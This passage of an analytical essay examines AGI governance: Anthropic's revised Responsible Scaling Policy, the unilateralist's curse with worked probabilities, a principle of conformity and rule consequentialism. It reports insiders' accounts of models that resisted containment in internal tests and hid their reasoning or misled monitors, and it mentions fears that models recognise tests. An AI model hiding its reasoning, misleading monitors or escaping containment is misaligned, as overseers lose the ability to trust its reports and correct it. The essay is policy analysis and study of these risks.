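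The other complaint is that the rule leaves all three worse off by their own figures. The lab and Westria each expect at least 1.8 billion deaths from the fighting, and Norland expects about 4.3 billion. Suppose they could have agreed to halt all AGI work under inspection, with an even chance that the agreement would last. If it collapsed, the lab would build its AGI, but without a war. Expected deaths would be 200 million by the lab's figures, 160 million by Westria's and 3.2 billion by Norland's.

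So all three should prefer the agreement, though anyone who also counted the patients AGI might cure would like it less. Negotiating is consistent with step 7, but each has to trust the others to keep the agreement, which is difficult if everyone accepts that an actor may break its word as soon as its own estimates favour doing so.

Even someone who cares only about results can't ignore this objection, though they can ignore the one about guidance. A rule that let the strongest army decide would give clear guidance and might still produce a catastrophe.

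### Anthropic's promise to pause

Real labs can make their reasoning public. Since September 2023, Anthropic has published its rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks. Early versions of Anthropic's policy consisted of if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards ready or pause.

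The promise had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces how it grew. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic loosen them if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it also had to press the US government to act. Many people nevertheless took the promise to be binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

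Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, helped develop the original idea in 2023. He recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company was expected to hurry to build its safeguards because falling short of its own published standard would be embarrassing, and that the idea did not depend on ironclad commitments.

When Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, it mainly argued that pausing while others continued would be dangerous. Anthropic (2026) also gave a reason unrelated to competitors: it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the danger was low, but passing did not show that the danger was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more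 powerful models exist.

The company that made these models had full access to them and still could not confidently estimate one fairly specific danger. Norland would be estimating a much vaguer danger from abroad, which should worry anyone who relies on step 6.

Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

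### When Anthropic would now wait for others

The current version is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation. Anthropic kept every safeguard it already had.

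An appendix covers how competitors' conduct would affect Anthropic's decisions. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If a competitor merely finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly copy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

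None of these promises applies to a close race against careless competitors, which is the situation the Westrian lab believes it is in. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so. Every company already has that freedom, so stating it does not constrain Anthropic.

If every developer adopted this appendix, two evenly matched companies that couldn't verify each other's precautions would both be free to continue, even if both were careful. Anthropic answers that developers should make their precautions easy for others to check. The promises would begin to bind to the extent that developers did this.

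The policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Anthropic may argue that its models add little risk because other companies' models would be dangerous anyway. It calls this marginal risk analysis, and it is a form of the replaceability argument that uses the expected baseline. If Anthropic relies on this argument, it must also describe how its competitors compare and what it has done to encourage regulation. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, however small its own contribution.

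The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports. When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of the directors, must also approve the report. That is more than step 7 requires of anyone. Still, all these people work for Anthropic or oversee it, and none of them represents the public at risk.

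### Who checks the estimate

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The second condition makes some sense, since anyone can criticise a report that omits nothing important.

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. This happens if Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. Since the July revision, the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools only keep progress from slowing down.

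The company reached a partial answer in November, while preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), the company warned in a draft of its stock-market filing that it might soon meet the threshold, and admitted that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it filed another draft stating that it had now met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The day before filing this second draft, it had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, judging that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

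As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall direction. But outside review is required only if a particular model has crossed the threshold, so Anthropic can believe that its research has reached the danger point without having to show an unredacted report to any outsider.

The trustees can close this gap. Since April they have been able to demand an outside review at any time, and they must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Reviewers see the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the company may have acted before they finish. The company says it will try to move the review earlier. Reviewers can publish their disagreements, but the company still makes the decision.

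Williams and Freund conclude that, for now, Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". It sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also think that, without its promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and a report that calls the risk unacceptable while justifying a release will not have the same effect.

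Even so, Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have kept its promise if doing so seriously hurt the company. It could have fallen behind, or used the exception by arguing that its contribution to the danger was small even when it was not. They think it was better to drop the promise openly and publish more. This is a reasonable defence of the company's honesty, but it does not show that the company should be the one to decide. They also think that anyone who blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

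### Labs that want someone else to stop them

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, published in September 2026, describes lab executives and researchers who believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. His former colleague Hubinger supported him but thought Anthropic was trying its best.

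US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in the same week because China would not join one. If China pulled ahead on AI, he said, "then nothing else matters". Taken literally, this would mean that no estimate of the danger from AGI, however high, could justify slowing down, whereas Westria relied on an estimate that better evidence might change.

Axios also reports a reason to doubt the labs' sincerity. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company that really wanted to be restrained would presumably welcome at least some of these proposals.

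In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or misled their monitors about it. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the best models for internal use. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases.

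Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't tell how common each view is. But the dispute itself is a problem for step 6, which requires each actor to use its own estimate, because a company with thousands of employees doesn't have a single estimate. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, so "the lab's estimate" means theirs, and a colleague who thinks the true figure is ten times higher has no vote.

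Less than a week after Mills's report, Anthropic did slow down alone. Amodei, its chief executive, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days.

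Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that delays put them at a competitive disadvantage. Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's six-week delay, since its shares rose by about 7%. That counts slightly against Russell's belief that investors would remove any chief executive who stopped. But a top lab may be well over six weeks ahead of its nearest rivals, so the delay is little evidence of whether a company could survive a year-long pause.

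Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first and partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He argues that AI is not a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because developers can change the odds by building carefully. He is right that the risk depends partly on what developers do, but it also depends on how difficult alignment is. Hubinger, who works on alignment for Amodei at Anthropic, has said that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one.

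Amodei also denies that he is hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He describes a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the leading company also encourages others to race to superintelligence, which does more harm than good if even the best company's precautions are woefully inadequate. Amodei and his critics disagree about whether those precautions are adequate, and at present Anthropic acts on Amodei's answer.

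### Opening an estimate to challenge

Publishing the reasons for an estimate lets critics examine them, which they cannot do when an executive keeps the estimate private. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, makes the case in eight numbered claims that the company's models will not cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own goals. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The report also lists ways its analysis could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A critic can dispute one claim and ask what happens to the rest of the argument if it is false.

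Anthropic also publishes safety goals with deadlines. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company committed in February to building, by January 2027, a system that could find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to look for them. It declared success in October. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but it had published the goal and deadline beforehand, which made it harder to lower the standard unnoticed.

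Some outsiders now see more than the published version. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They can catch mistakes that a reader of a redacted report would miss, but Anthropic invited them and adopted the arrangement voluntarily.

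Publishing the estimate would also have changed the quarrel over Westria, because Norland's scientists could have checked the lab's argument for 5% for flaws. They might have found one, and the lab's admission of a high absolute risk might even have strengthened Norland's case for bombing. But they might also have found the argument better than they expected and lowered their own estimate of 80%, which the lab's unpublished estimate gave them no reason to do.

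## The unilateralist's curse when both building and stopping are possible

Norland could get its way over Westria by holding the most extreme estimate. The unilateralist's curse gives similar power to the most optimistic of several well-meaning actors, even when they are not in conflict. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

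One of their examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

### How well-meaning actors go wrong

Suppose *N* actors can each launch a project whose true value to everyone is *V*. Each actor's estimate is *V* plus an independent random error, and an actor launches the project if its estimate is above zero.

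Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that an error is smaller than *x*. If *V* is negative, an actor judges the project correctly as long as its error is smaller than −*V*, the amount that would make the project look worthwhile. The chance of this is *F*(−*V*), and the chance that all *N* actors judge correctly is *F*(−*V*) multiplied by itself *N* times. So the chance that at least one of them launches a bad project is

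1 − *F*(−*V*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

Now let *V* be −1, and let the errors be normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. *F*(1) is about 84%, so a single actor has a 16% chance of launching the project by mistake. The chance that at least one actor does so is just under 50% with four actors, 58% with five, and 97% with 20.

The actors in this model are neither selfish nor biased towards optimism. The average of their five estimates will probably be close to the true value of −1. But the highest of the five will on average be about 1.16 above the true value, so the actor with the highest estimate typically expects a small benefit when the true result is a substantial loss. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

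The danger depends on how bad the project is relative to how much people's estimates of it vary. With five actors, a project worth −2 goes ahead only 11% of the time, because it looks bad to nearly everyone, while a project worth −0.5 goes ahead 84% of the time. Informed people's estimates of the risk from AGI vary enormously, so even a very bad launch could look good to someone.

### Building, attacking and refusing to sign

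None of the examples in the paper is about AI, but we can apply its formula to AGI in three ways.

Suppose any of five labs could build AGI, and building it now would be a mistake with a value of −1. The chance that at least one builds it is 58%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that in such cases the least cautious developer determines the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could build AGI soon, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run.

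Now suppose any of five states could halt AGI by force, and doing so would be a mistake, perhaps because the resulting war would be worse than the danger it removed. The same formula applies to any project, so if this mistake also has a value of −1, the chance that some state attacks is again 58%.

Five possible attackers may be too many to assume. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research, though they think either might risk it if the other's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. If only those two could attack, the chance of a mistaken attack would be 29%. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could increase the number of possible attackers, because it lets any member attack first and face review afterwards. If 20 members could attack and each relied on its own estimate, the chance of a mistaken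 attack would be 97%.

The curse can also stop good projects. Suppose a treaty to halt AGI would be worth +1, but any of five parties can block it by refusing to sign. Each party has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the treaty harmful, so the chance that at least one refuses is again 58%. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They think some vetoes reflect honest disagreement about the common good.

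All three mistakes are possible in the same world. If a treaty would be best, then five labs must hold back, five states must not launch their missiles and five parties must sign. Each of these 15 judgements has an 84% chance of being right, so if they are independent, the chance that all are right is about 7.5%.

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the value of building or halting AGI. But they show that the curse counts against letting the most confident actor on either side decide, which step 7 permits, without favouring building or halting as such.

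However, a lab that wrongly holds back or a government that wrongly refuses a treaty can often reconsider, while nobody can reverse extinction or a nuclear war.

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, studied a similar problem within organisations. An organisation accepts more bad projects if either of two managers can approve a project alone, and rejects more good ones if both must approve. Sah and Stiglitz choose between these rules by looking at the projects on which the managers disagree. If those projects would lose money on average, both managers should have to approve.

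This suggests requiring many approvals for anything that could kill billions of people, whether a launch or an attack. It also suggests giving few parties a veto over a treaty, if having no treaty is more dangerous than having a bad one.

### What a rational actor would do

An actor that knows about the curse can correct for it without talking to anyone, by considering the case in which its own decision makes a difference. A lab's decision changes whether AGI gets built only if every other lab holds back, which suggests that they all think building is a mistake. So the lab should judge the project as if it already knew that the others were against it.

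Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires. They assume that the values of possible projects follow the same bell curve, centred on zero, as the errors in the actors' estimates, and that all the actors know this and use the same threshold. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

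For four actors and a project worth −1, raising the threshold from zero to 1 cuts the chance of a mistaken launch from 50% to 9%. It also raises the chance that nobody launches a project worth +1 from less than 0.1% to about 6%.

Even rational actors make many mistakes when they can't communicate, so some people are wrong to conclude that the curse afflicts only irrational actors. They are right, though, that it isn't rational for everyone to act on their own estimate without considering why others hold back.

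A note in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, helps explain why. Each actor sees a red or green light that indicates whether to go ahead, and a green light is right 75% of the time. If everyone who sees green goes ahead, bad projects happen too often. If everyone holds back regardless of the light, their restraint gives no information about the project, so an actor who sees green should go ahead after all. The solution is for each actor who sees green to go ahead with a probability below 100% that falls as the number of actors rises.

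Suppose there are 15 actors, red lights are also right 75% of the time, and good and bad projects are equally common and equally important. An actor who sees green should then go ahead about 15% of the time. If everyone follows this policy, a bad project still happens 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone always obeys the light. Sharing what they see through a vote would reduce the risk much further, since a majority would approve a bad project less than 2% of the time.

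Evidence also suggests that most people do not reason this way. Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, had people vote alongside two computers on whether a ball drawn from a jar was red or blue. A subject won $2 if the majority was right. If the ball was red, both computers voted red, and if it was blue, each voted blue with a set probability. The subjects knew these rules but did not see the computers' votes.

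A subject's vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue. So the subject should always vote blue, even if nine of the ten balls in the jar are red. When subjects received no feedback, 79% failed to work this out, and 50% failed even with detailed feedback after every round.

Other subjects saw the computers' votes before casting their own, and only 22% failed. When Esponda and Vespa then gave the successful ones the original version, in which they had to imagine the votes, 79% failed. People seem to learn much more from disagreement they can see than from disagreement they have to imagine. A chief executive would probably do better to hear what rival labs and outside critics think than to imagine it.

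A lab has one good reason to resist the correction. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project is worth the same whoever launches it, but a lab may believe that AGI is coming anyway and would be safer in its hands. Its decision would then matter even if its rivals go ahead, so it can't assume that they all think building is a mistake. But the lab must estimate how much safer it is than its rivals, and the labs that most overestimate their safety will be the most eager to build.

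The physicist Joseph Rotblat made a similar judgement about a rival. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

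### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who act for the common good and could launch or block something alone. Such people should become less willing to do either, enough that the group no longer acts or blocks too often. They can do this in three ways.

The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This is the natural remedy when they disagree because they know different things. It works less well when the information is dangerous, since a lab can't safely publish instructions for building AGI to find out whether it should build it. The actors may also still disagree after the discussion.

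They can also treat other people's disagreement as evidence that they may be wrong. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions, and who know each other's conclusions, cannot continue to disagree. Real people start from different assumptions, so the theorem does not require an executive who estimates a 2% risk to adopt a critic's 20%. But an executive who does not change the estimate at all should be able to explain what the critic has missed.

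Or they can defer in action while keeping their own beliefs, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought." The executive could keep believing the 2% figure but leave the launch to a collective decision. Even letting the tallest person decide would help, because one person makes fewer mistakes than the most optimistic of five. A majority vote is much better. The table compares these rules for five actors with independent errors.

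| Who decides | Chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a project worth +1 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can launch it | 58% | 0.01% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |
| The tallest of the five | 16% | 16% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 3% |

If actors can't hold a vote, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each should imagine one and follow the likely result. They also suggest obeying existing laws and customs where these prevent people from acting alone. This works less well across countries, because even if every lab obeys its national law, AGI will probably be built in the country that views it most favourably.

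Scientists have sometimes created a collective procedure where none existed. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. The example is encouraging, but AI companies have far more money at stake than the microbiologists did.

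People who believe that only results matter can still defer in action. Rule consequentialists could treat deference as a genuine moral rule, and other consequentialists could use it as a guide to getting better results.

### Who should vote

Bostrom and colleagues' voting rule gives a vote to everyone who could launch the project. They point out that these people are often fairly easy to identify, but they see serious problems with excluding everyone else.

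One problem with giving a vote only to those capable of building AGI is that it excludes those who could have become capable and chose not to. Suppose 30 companies consider building AGI, which would be a mistake with a value of −1. About 25 judge correctly and never start an AGI programme. The other five judge wrongly and spend years becoming capable of building it. If only those five may vote and none has changed its mind, they will vote five to nil in favour of building, and the 25 that were right will have no say.

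People who would live with the consequences may also deserve a say. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a project favoured by two of the three actors able to carry it out but opposed by almost all of the millions of people it would affect. A vote among the three would approve it. Similarly, a vote among states with enough missiles to halt AGI would leave out most of the people who might die in the resulting war.

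But a larger electorate may know less. If the question is whether to publish a method for making a deadly virus, outsiders can't fully judge the danger without seeing the method, and showing it to them amounts to publishing it. AGI is an easier case because the public doesn't need a lab's code to understand that experts disagree about whether its product could kill everyone, or to say how much risk it would accept.

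Bostrom and colleagues also consider a country that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They see reasons to exclude it, because the other countries have agreed to give up some of their freedom and it has not. This seems fair, but excluding a reckless lab from a vote would not stop it from building AGI.

A vote among those able to act can also strengthen people who are already powerful. The 2013 version of the paper gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses that any one of them could destroy by withdrawing. Society is better off if each boss leaves when he wants to than if they all learn to respect a majority. A few AI companies that coordinated on safety might learn to coordinate against their customers, which is another reason to include outsiders.

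### Galileo, Ellsberg and other dissenters

Some historical cases are awkward for the principle of conformity. In the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, which they call embarrassing for their argument. The 2016 version omits Galileo but keeps the example of Daniel Ellsberg, whose leak of the Pentagon Papers revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the other people with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret.

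*The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good* (Hornbein, 2020) also cites Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and others who did great good by defying the people around them. Hornbein argues that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold dissenters back, so a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further. He accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution, but thinks people already understand its dangers and that well-meaning individuals who act alone add little to them.

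Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful dissenters better than failed ones. This is especially relevant to extinction, since nobody would be left to record the mistake. They also suggest that people in the past deferred too much to authority, in which case the curse may have helped by pushing the other way. If people still defer too much in some field, removing the curse there could make things worse.

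They also reply that humanity may have been lucky. The long series of successes from acting alone may all have depended on science turning out to be beneficial, in which case they count as one lucky outcome rather than many independent pieces of evidence that acting alone is wise. If AGI, unlike earlier inventions, could kill everyone, those successes are weak evidence about whether acting alone on AGI is wise.

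Most of Hornbein's examples also fall outside the model, which assumes that everyone is trying to promote the same common good. Schindler's opponents had not made a random error about the value of saving Jews from the Nazis, and slave owners were not trying to promote Tubman's good. Another of Hornbein's heroes, Stanislav Petrov, was the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. His case fits the model better but supports a different conclusion. He did good by helping to prevent an irreversible act, which is a reason to require many people's agreement before a nuclear launch.

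Ellsberg remains a difficult case if only insiders vote, though not necessarily if the American public votes too. Using the principle to silence an AI researcher who wants to warn people that a model is dangerous would be a serious mistake, because others can usually examine and rebut a mistaken warning, whereas nobody can reverse a superintelligence's escape.

Conformity can also damage a group's judgement. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) presents a mathematical model of groups whose members want one another's approval. When few people ask awkward questions, the others take each question for opposition and stop cooperating with the person who asked it. Fewer people then bother to think for themselves, even if nobody intends this, so a lab with this problem could learn very little from a vote.

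Deferring in action avoids some of this damage because people can still disagree aloud. A comment on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* summarizes this as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally."

### Where institutions already help

Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, accepts the mathematics but thinks society often copes with the curse. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he gives the example of a scientist whose software finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The scientist should almost certainly pass it on, even though others might be more pessimistic, because many later tests exist to catch dangerous drugs. Entrepreneurs likewise pursue ideas that most people think are worthless. Most fail, but society gains from the few who succeed.

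In both cases somebody can stop a bad idea before it does much damage. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where this protection is missing. He names rare, extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three groups. He adds that people have little data on extreme disasters and must rely on theory, so their estimates vary more and the curse is stronger.

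His response also suggests when AI developers could safely go back to trusting their own judgement. If a regulator could reliably test models and stop dangerous ones from running, a lab could propose a model as freely as the scientist proposes a drug. But if a model could escape during training, the lab would have to submit it before training began.

### Shared mistakes and convenient beliefs

The 58% figure holds only if the errors are independent, and AI developers' errors probably aren't. Developers read the same papers, hire from one another and run similar tests. If all five made exactly the same error, they would behave like one actor, and the chance of a mistaken launch would fall to 16%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, it would be about 41%.

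This weakens the curse, but it also makes voting a less effective remedy. At that correlation, the chance that a majority of the five approves a bad project rises from 3% to about 11%. If all five shared the same blind spot, a unanimous vote would be no more reliable than one lab's opinion. Using AI to check the decision might not help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that AI agents built on the same model can make correlated errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

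Motivated reasoning, in which people believe what suits them, is a separate problem. Suppose the hope of profit and fame raises every lab's estimate by half a point, and the errors are otherwise independent. Each lab then has a 31% chance of approving a project worth −1, and the chance that at least one of five launches it rises from 58% to 84%. A majority vote would wrongly approve the project about 17% of the time. If the bias were a full point, the vote would be no better than a coin toss, however many labs took part.

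Supporters of a halt can deceive themselves too. A government that expects to lose the race has a reason to exaggerate the danger of AGI and underestimate the danger of bombing a rival's data centres. Giving more governments in the same position a vote would not correct this bias, just as including more labs would not correct theirs. A vote that included people with different interests would do better, especially people who had no money in AI and would not gain power from stopping it.

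## The case for rules that bind confident actors

Someone who believes that only results matter can still object to step 7. Under step 5, only expected harm counts, but the step doesn't specify whether to count the harm from a single act, such as one launch, or from a general practice in which labs and governments launch, bomb or seize things whenever their own estimates favour it. The practice may be terrible even if some of the acts are good.

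### Testing acts and testing rules

Consequentialists hold that results determine what is right, but they disagree about whether to judge acts directly by their results or by rules chosen for their results. The philosopher Brad Hooker describes both views in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*. Act-consequentialists consider an act wrong if some available alternative would have done more good. Rule-consequentialists consider it wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it. Hooker thinks 90% is a defensible majority because it is close to everyone but leaves enough people outside that the code needs rules for dealing with them.

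A murder that did slightly more good than any alternative would pass the act test but fail the rule test, because people who accepted murder whenever they thought it slightly better would be frightening to live among.

Hooker also requires expected value to be calculated from justified probability estimates, not "whatever crazy estimates of probabilities people might assign". So an executive who believes the risk from AGI is 2% can't rely on that figure unless it fits the available evidence, including evidence the executive has overlooked. This requirement weakens step 6, although well-informed people who have seen different evidence may still reach different justified estimates.

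Even most act-consequentialists don't want people to calculate the best act each time. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives several reasons. People often don't know all their options, or how likely and how bad the possible results of each would be. Finding out can take more time and effort than the decision is worth, as when someone spends months walking to work while choosing between two cheap bicycles. Self-interest leads people to underestimate the harm they do to others. Because everyone knows this, nobody could relax among neighbours who would steal or break a promise whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best.

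The bicycle problem matters less for AGI, where the stakes justify great effort to get better information. Ignorance matters more, since even Anthropic could not tell whether its own models had crossed a biological-weapons threshold. Peter Singer and David Lewis disputed the point about trust, arguing that it would survive among people who calculated the consequences of every act. They may be right about neighbours who share aims and have known one another for years, but rival labs and governments have much less reason to trust one another.

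### Three rules compared

An example with invented numbers shows how to compare rules. Suppose that on 100 occasions an actor feels sure that a drastic step, such as launching an AGI or bombing someone else's, would save lives on balance. On 70 of them the actor is right, and the step saves 100 million lives. On the other 30 the actor is wrong, and the step causes a net loss of life.

If actors follow their own estimates, all 100 steps go ahead. If they may act only after an outside check, the reviewers stop 24 of the 30 mistakes but also 14 of the 70 good steps, and because of the delay, the remaining good steps save a tenth fewer lives. If nobody may act alone, the actor has to persuade other labs or states to decide jointly. They approve one of the 30 mistakes and 35 of the 70 good steps, and the longer delay halves the number of lives each good step saves.

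| Rule that actors accept | Average result if a mistake costs 50 million lives | If it costs 400 million | If it costs 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act when your own estimate favours it | 55 million saved | 50 million lost | 230 million lost |
| Act only after an outside check | 47 million saved | 26 million saved | 10 million lost |
| Never act alone | 17 million saved | 14 million saved | 7.5 million saved |

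Acting on one's own estimate works best only if a mistake kills fewer than about 82 million people, roughly four-fifths as many as a success saves. Joint decisions work best if a mistake kills more than about 6.6 times as many people as a success saves, and outside checks work best in between. So actors who are right 70% of the time can do worse by acting on their own estimates, unless their mistakes are fairly mild.

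The table leaves out how knowing which rule others accept changes what people do. If any confident government might attack, labs hide their work and test it less, as the Westrian lab did when Norland threatened it. Suppose this causes ten million deaths per occasion, whether or not anyone attacks. Acting on one's own estimate is then best only if a mistake causes fewer than 40 million deaths.

### What an intention does to rivals

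Andrew Critch describes harm of this kind in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first lab with a safe AGI should use it to shut down all the others by force. The lab might do this through hacking, propaganda campaigns, threats or tiny robots that destroy chips.

A lab with this plan has to hire people who can at least tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch expects other institutions to avoid working with the lab. As the team grows, its members know one another less well, and a recruit who voices doubts starts to look like someone who might betray the plan. If the lab obtains a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut the lab down or defend themselves, and that pressure will make it harder to check whether the AI is safe.

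Rivals will hear about the plan, partly because people change jobs. They will learn that another company is prepared to destroy their hardware, and some may fear for their physical safety. Critch thinks they will then take more risks to get to AGI first. The lab's plan will have sped up the race it was meant to end, perhaps years before the lab could carry it out.

Critch reasons from how organisations behave and presents no data. He could not easily have studied a leading lab that planned a pivotal act, since by his account OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to endorse such a plan. But the mechanism is plausible, and an actor who estimates only the immediate deaths from a pivotal act will miss it.

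Critch would prefer a lab to demonstrate its AI's surprising abilities to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology. One commenter answered that people favour pivotal acts because they doubt that anyone will listen, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Others pointed out that governments had not even banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous. These are fair objections. Critch gives good reasons to think that planning to act alone has more drawbacks than it seems to, but he does not weigh those drawbacks against the danger that persuasion will fail.

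### Rules for worlds in which you are wrong

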